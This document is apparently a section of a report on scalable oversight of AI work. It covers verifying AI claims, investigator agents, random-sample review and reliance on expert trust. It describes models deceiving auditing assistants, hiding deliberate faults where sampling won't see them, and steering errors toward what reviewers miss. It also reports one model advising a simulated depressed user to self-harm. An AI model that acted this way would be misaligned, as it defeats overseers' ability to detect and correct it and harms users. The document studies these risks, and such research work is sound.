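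Zhang and colleagues apply this to matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices A and B directly takes 15,600 additions and multiplications. Suppose an AI says the product is C. The person picks a random list t of 20 zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and separately multiplies it by C. The two results always agree if C is right, and differ at least half the time if C contains any error. Five checks take the evidence to about 31, past the threshold, and need 11,700 operations.

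Checking saves little work in this example, but the saving grows quickly with the size of the matrices. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, direct multiplication takes about two billion operations and five checks take about 30 million. The person has to know how to do the check and why it catches errors, but does not need to know how the AI found C.

Few claims have a check this good. In another of the paper's examples, an AI says that a conference schedule has no conflicts, which means that 100 requirements all hold. The organiser draws one at random and compares the entries with the original records. If only one requirement fails, each draw has a 1 in 100 chance of selecting it. When the organiser does each check correctly 90% of the time, reaching the threshold takes 332 passes. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker. An ordinary argument is more like the schedule than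 the matrix, because one wrong step among hundreds leaves the others looking fine.

More checks also give a correct claim more chances to fail through somebody's mistake. If a is the smallest chance that an honest AI answers a question adequately, then:

**chance of accepting a true claim over K rounds ≥ (a × c)<sup>K</sup>**

With a and c both at 99%, this is about 90% for five rounds but only 13% for a hundred.

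The guarantee applies only to claims that are definitely true or false, which rules out questions of taste and contested judgements. It also excludes claims about how a program behaves on every input, which include much of what a software reviewer wants to know. The value of c has to hold even when the AI gives accurate details in a deliberately confusing way, and nobody has measured c for people.

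Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a weaker AI model played the person, though without the prescribed checks or the threshold. With one pair of models, answers to advanced science questions that the verifier accepted unchanged were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On a much harder exam, however, the same verifier accepted 32.1% of wrong first answers and only 25% of right ones. The researchers suggest that it may have challenged only what it partly understood. If so, asking questions is a poor substitute for a check with a known chance of catching an error.

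### AI assistants that investigate other models

An overseer may want to know how an AI system behaves in general, which no single claim can establish. Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for studying AI systems, proposes using computing power to help people understand them. It would train specialised AI assistants to search through records, test other models and report their findings in terms people can use.

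The proposal relies on bad behavior being easier to confirm than to find. It is hard to find a situation in which a coding assistant inserts malicious code, but once one is found, a person can look at the example and see what happened. Because confirmation is easy, an automatic judge can also score millions of attempts, and developers can train the assistant on those scores.

In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann describes an overseer who starts with a vague worry, such as that a model flatters its users. A tool called Docent turns the worry into a rubric, a detailed procedure for deciding whether a conversation shows the behaviour, which human experts can read and correct. Other AI models, called investigator agents, then learn to find situations that produce the behaviour. In one case they found that a model advised a simulated user with depression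 to injure themselves, a rare response that ordinary testing could easily have missed.

The person has to understand the rubric and the examples, which takes far less time than reading every conversation. But the search shows what a model can do, not how often it does it. Schwettmann says Transluce is building realistic simulated users to measure how often.

Transluce has also trained assistants to describe what individual parts of a neural network respond to. The researchers score each description by how accurately a language model can use it to predict when that part will be active. A small specialised model produced better descriptions than GPT-4, a general model that was probably about ten times its size. So an assistant may not need to be as capable overall as the systems it studies.

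As with the invented words for machine concepts, a description could score well because it suits the model making the predictions, yet mean little to a person. Transluce's researchers spot-checked the best-scoring descriptions and found them better than human-written ones. For future assistants, they propose a stronger test that would measure understanding directly, by checking whether people who have used an assistant can correctly answer questions about the system under study.

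One objection is that the assistant needs oversight too, because it might make mistakes or mislead its users. The model under study might also learn to deceive the assistant, especially if developers train that model to get good reports. Transluce replies that assistants can be much smaller than the most advanced systems, and so are less likely to develop strange properties. It hopes that a sufficiently powerful assistant would catch deception in the model it studies. When behaviour is too complex to confirm directly, Transluce expects that an assistant could break it into simpler ideas that people or programs can check one at a time.

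An assistant's small size is a reasonable ground for trusting its motives, but it may also limit what the assistant can detect. In the prover-verifier experiments, a verifier with about a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was too weak to be useful. Breaking behaviour into simpler ideas is a form of decomposition, so somebody still has to judge whether the pieces together account for the behaviour. Developers could also keep the assistant out of training and use it only for audits, so that the model it audits has less opportunity to learn how to fool it. The assistant would then lose much of its value, because developers could use its reports to detect bad behaviour but not to train that behaviour away.

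When an assistant reports a fault, it can show the example for a person to confirm, but when it reports finding nothing, the person has to trust that the search was thorough. An organisation can test how thoroughly the assistant searches by planting known faults in a model and counting how many it finds, though the result applies only to faults like the planted ones.

### Studying a few cases deeply

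The team in the earlier example could spend 90 minutes on each of 100 actions instead of 54 seconds on each of 10,000. If it chooses the 100 at random and finds no faults, it also learns something about the other 9,900.

If a fraction f of all actions is faulty, the chance that n random ones are all faultless is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. To rule out a fault rate of f or more with 95% confidence, the team needs enough reviews to make that chance at most 5%:

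**n ≥ log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − f)**

For small f this is close to 3/f.

| Fault rate to rule out | Faultless reviews needed | Time at 100 reviews a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | About two days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | Almost 6 years |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | More than 570 years |

If the team finds one fault, it needs 473 reviews instead of 299 to rule out a fault rate of 1%. A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 100 faulty actions a week. That may be acceptable for formatting errors, but not if each fault could leak a customer's records. In that case, the team can't review enough cases to rule out the lower rates that matter.

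The table's figures also hold only if reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half, they need 598 reviews instead of 299. If they lack the concept needed to see the fault at all, no number of reviews is enough. Deep review therefore still requires reviewers to take the time to understand the work, but for few enough cases that they have that time.

The team could train a model on its verdicts and have the model judge the work the team doesn't review. But if 1% of the work is faulty, a team that reviews 100 pieces a week will find only about one fault a week, so the model will have very few examples of faults to learn from. The team would probably have to plant faults to get more examples.

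Suppose it does, and the model learns to flag 80 of the 100 faulty actions each week, along with 20 sound ones. Reviewers would then find a fault in four out of five cases they check, instead of one in a hundred. But reviewing the 100 flagged cases takes the whole week, which leaves no time to check a random sample of the unflagged actions, where the other 20 faults remain. Reviewers would need to check about 1,500 unflagged actions as well to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those faults.

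The missed faults are unlikely to be random. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training pushes an AI's mistakes towards the ones that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A model that learned from those reviewers would tend to miss the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that nobody can directly measure whether training on cases people can judge carries over to cases they can't, so developers would have to predict whether it does.

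Deliberately hidden faults are an even bigger problem. Random sampling works because each action has the same chance of review, but a system that can tell which actions people will examine can behave well on those and misbehave on others. An organisation can reduce this risk by choosing the sample after the AI has acted. But a single deliberate action might be enough to cause harm. If the system misbehaved in one of the 520,000 actions the team handles in a year, a random sample of 100 a week would have about a 1% chance of including it. Even if the sample included it, a reviewer might find the fault only after the damage was done.

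### Trust in experts and institutions

People already rely on a lot of work that they don't understand. A patient takes a drug because a doctor prescribed it and a regulator approved it. Other people have taken the time to understand the drug, so the patient only has to judge whether those people are competent and honest. Qualifications, past results and the knowledge that a careless doctor can lose their licence all help the patient judge this.

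The classification of finite simple groups shows how much such trust can achieve and how long it can leave a mistake uncorrected. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles, so nearly everyone who used the theorem relied on arguments they had not checked. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker (2026) are studying the role of trust and consensus in the project.

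Daniel Gorenstein, one of the leaders of the effort to classify the finite simple groups, announced in 1983 that the classification was complete. But an important gap remained until 2004, when mathematicians closed it with a 1,221-page proof, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese article on Axiom's work. In formalising the classification, Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, besides many small errors. The most substantial concerned a component called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a flaw in a published argument had lasted for almost 40 years. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided the flaw by taking an alternative route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

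Yet the theorem was true, so mathematicians who trusted the experts had the right answer for decades, even though the written proof had gaps. The experts understood the subject well enough to have good reasons, beyond any single argument, for believing the result. They also worked in many places and could correct one another.

AI systems may lack that second advantage. A contributor to the discussion of *Scalable oversight at Resolution* argues that science doesn't owe its reliability to the fine judgement of individual researchers, and that similar AI models can't independently correct one another. If three reviewers each miss a certain kind of fault 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it less than 1% of the time. But if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three can miss it 20% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI outputs to be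 more alike than human ones because models share weights, data and training methods. An organisation that wants several AI opinions should therefore use models from different developers, though even these may have learned from much of the same text.

An AI system's good record is also harder to interpret than a doctor's. People who know no medicine can eventually see whether a doctor's patients recover. An AI system can build a similar record on tasks with visible results, but if people could check only its easier work, that record is weak evidence of how well it does the rest. And when no available expert has learned the concepts behind a piece of AI work, other people have no expert judgement to rely on.

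### Limiting AI work to what people can review

An organisation can also ask for less work rather than try to make the work quicker to understand. In the earlier inequality, this means lowering the number of actions N and the number of new concepts K until the total time needed fits the time available. At 90 minutes per review, the team could allow 100 actions in an ordinary week and 86 in a week when one reviewer has to learn a concept that takes 20 hours.

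Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean, already requires contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them, according to a rule quoted in the Fermat timeline from Anthropic. The rule keeps the library readable, but contributors have to wait, and the timeline notes that more than 2,600 proposed changes were open in mid-2026. Mathlib suggests that projects in a hurry set up their own repositories, and the Fermat proof is one that went elsewhere. AI work in general can also move to places that review less if only one organisation adopts a limit.

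Anthropic takes a different view in its announcement of the proof, saying that formal proof may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with what AI produces, though it should not replace explanations that people can follow. The argument is strong in mathematics, where the checker is reliable and delay does real harm. It doesn't apply to work with no formal statement, where faster production leaves each reviewer with less time.

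A limit could also apply only to irreversible actions, for which the framework for multi-agent systems would keep human reviewers. The team would first have to identify which actions are irreversible, and a person who doesn't understand an action may wrongly judge it harmless.
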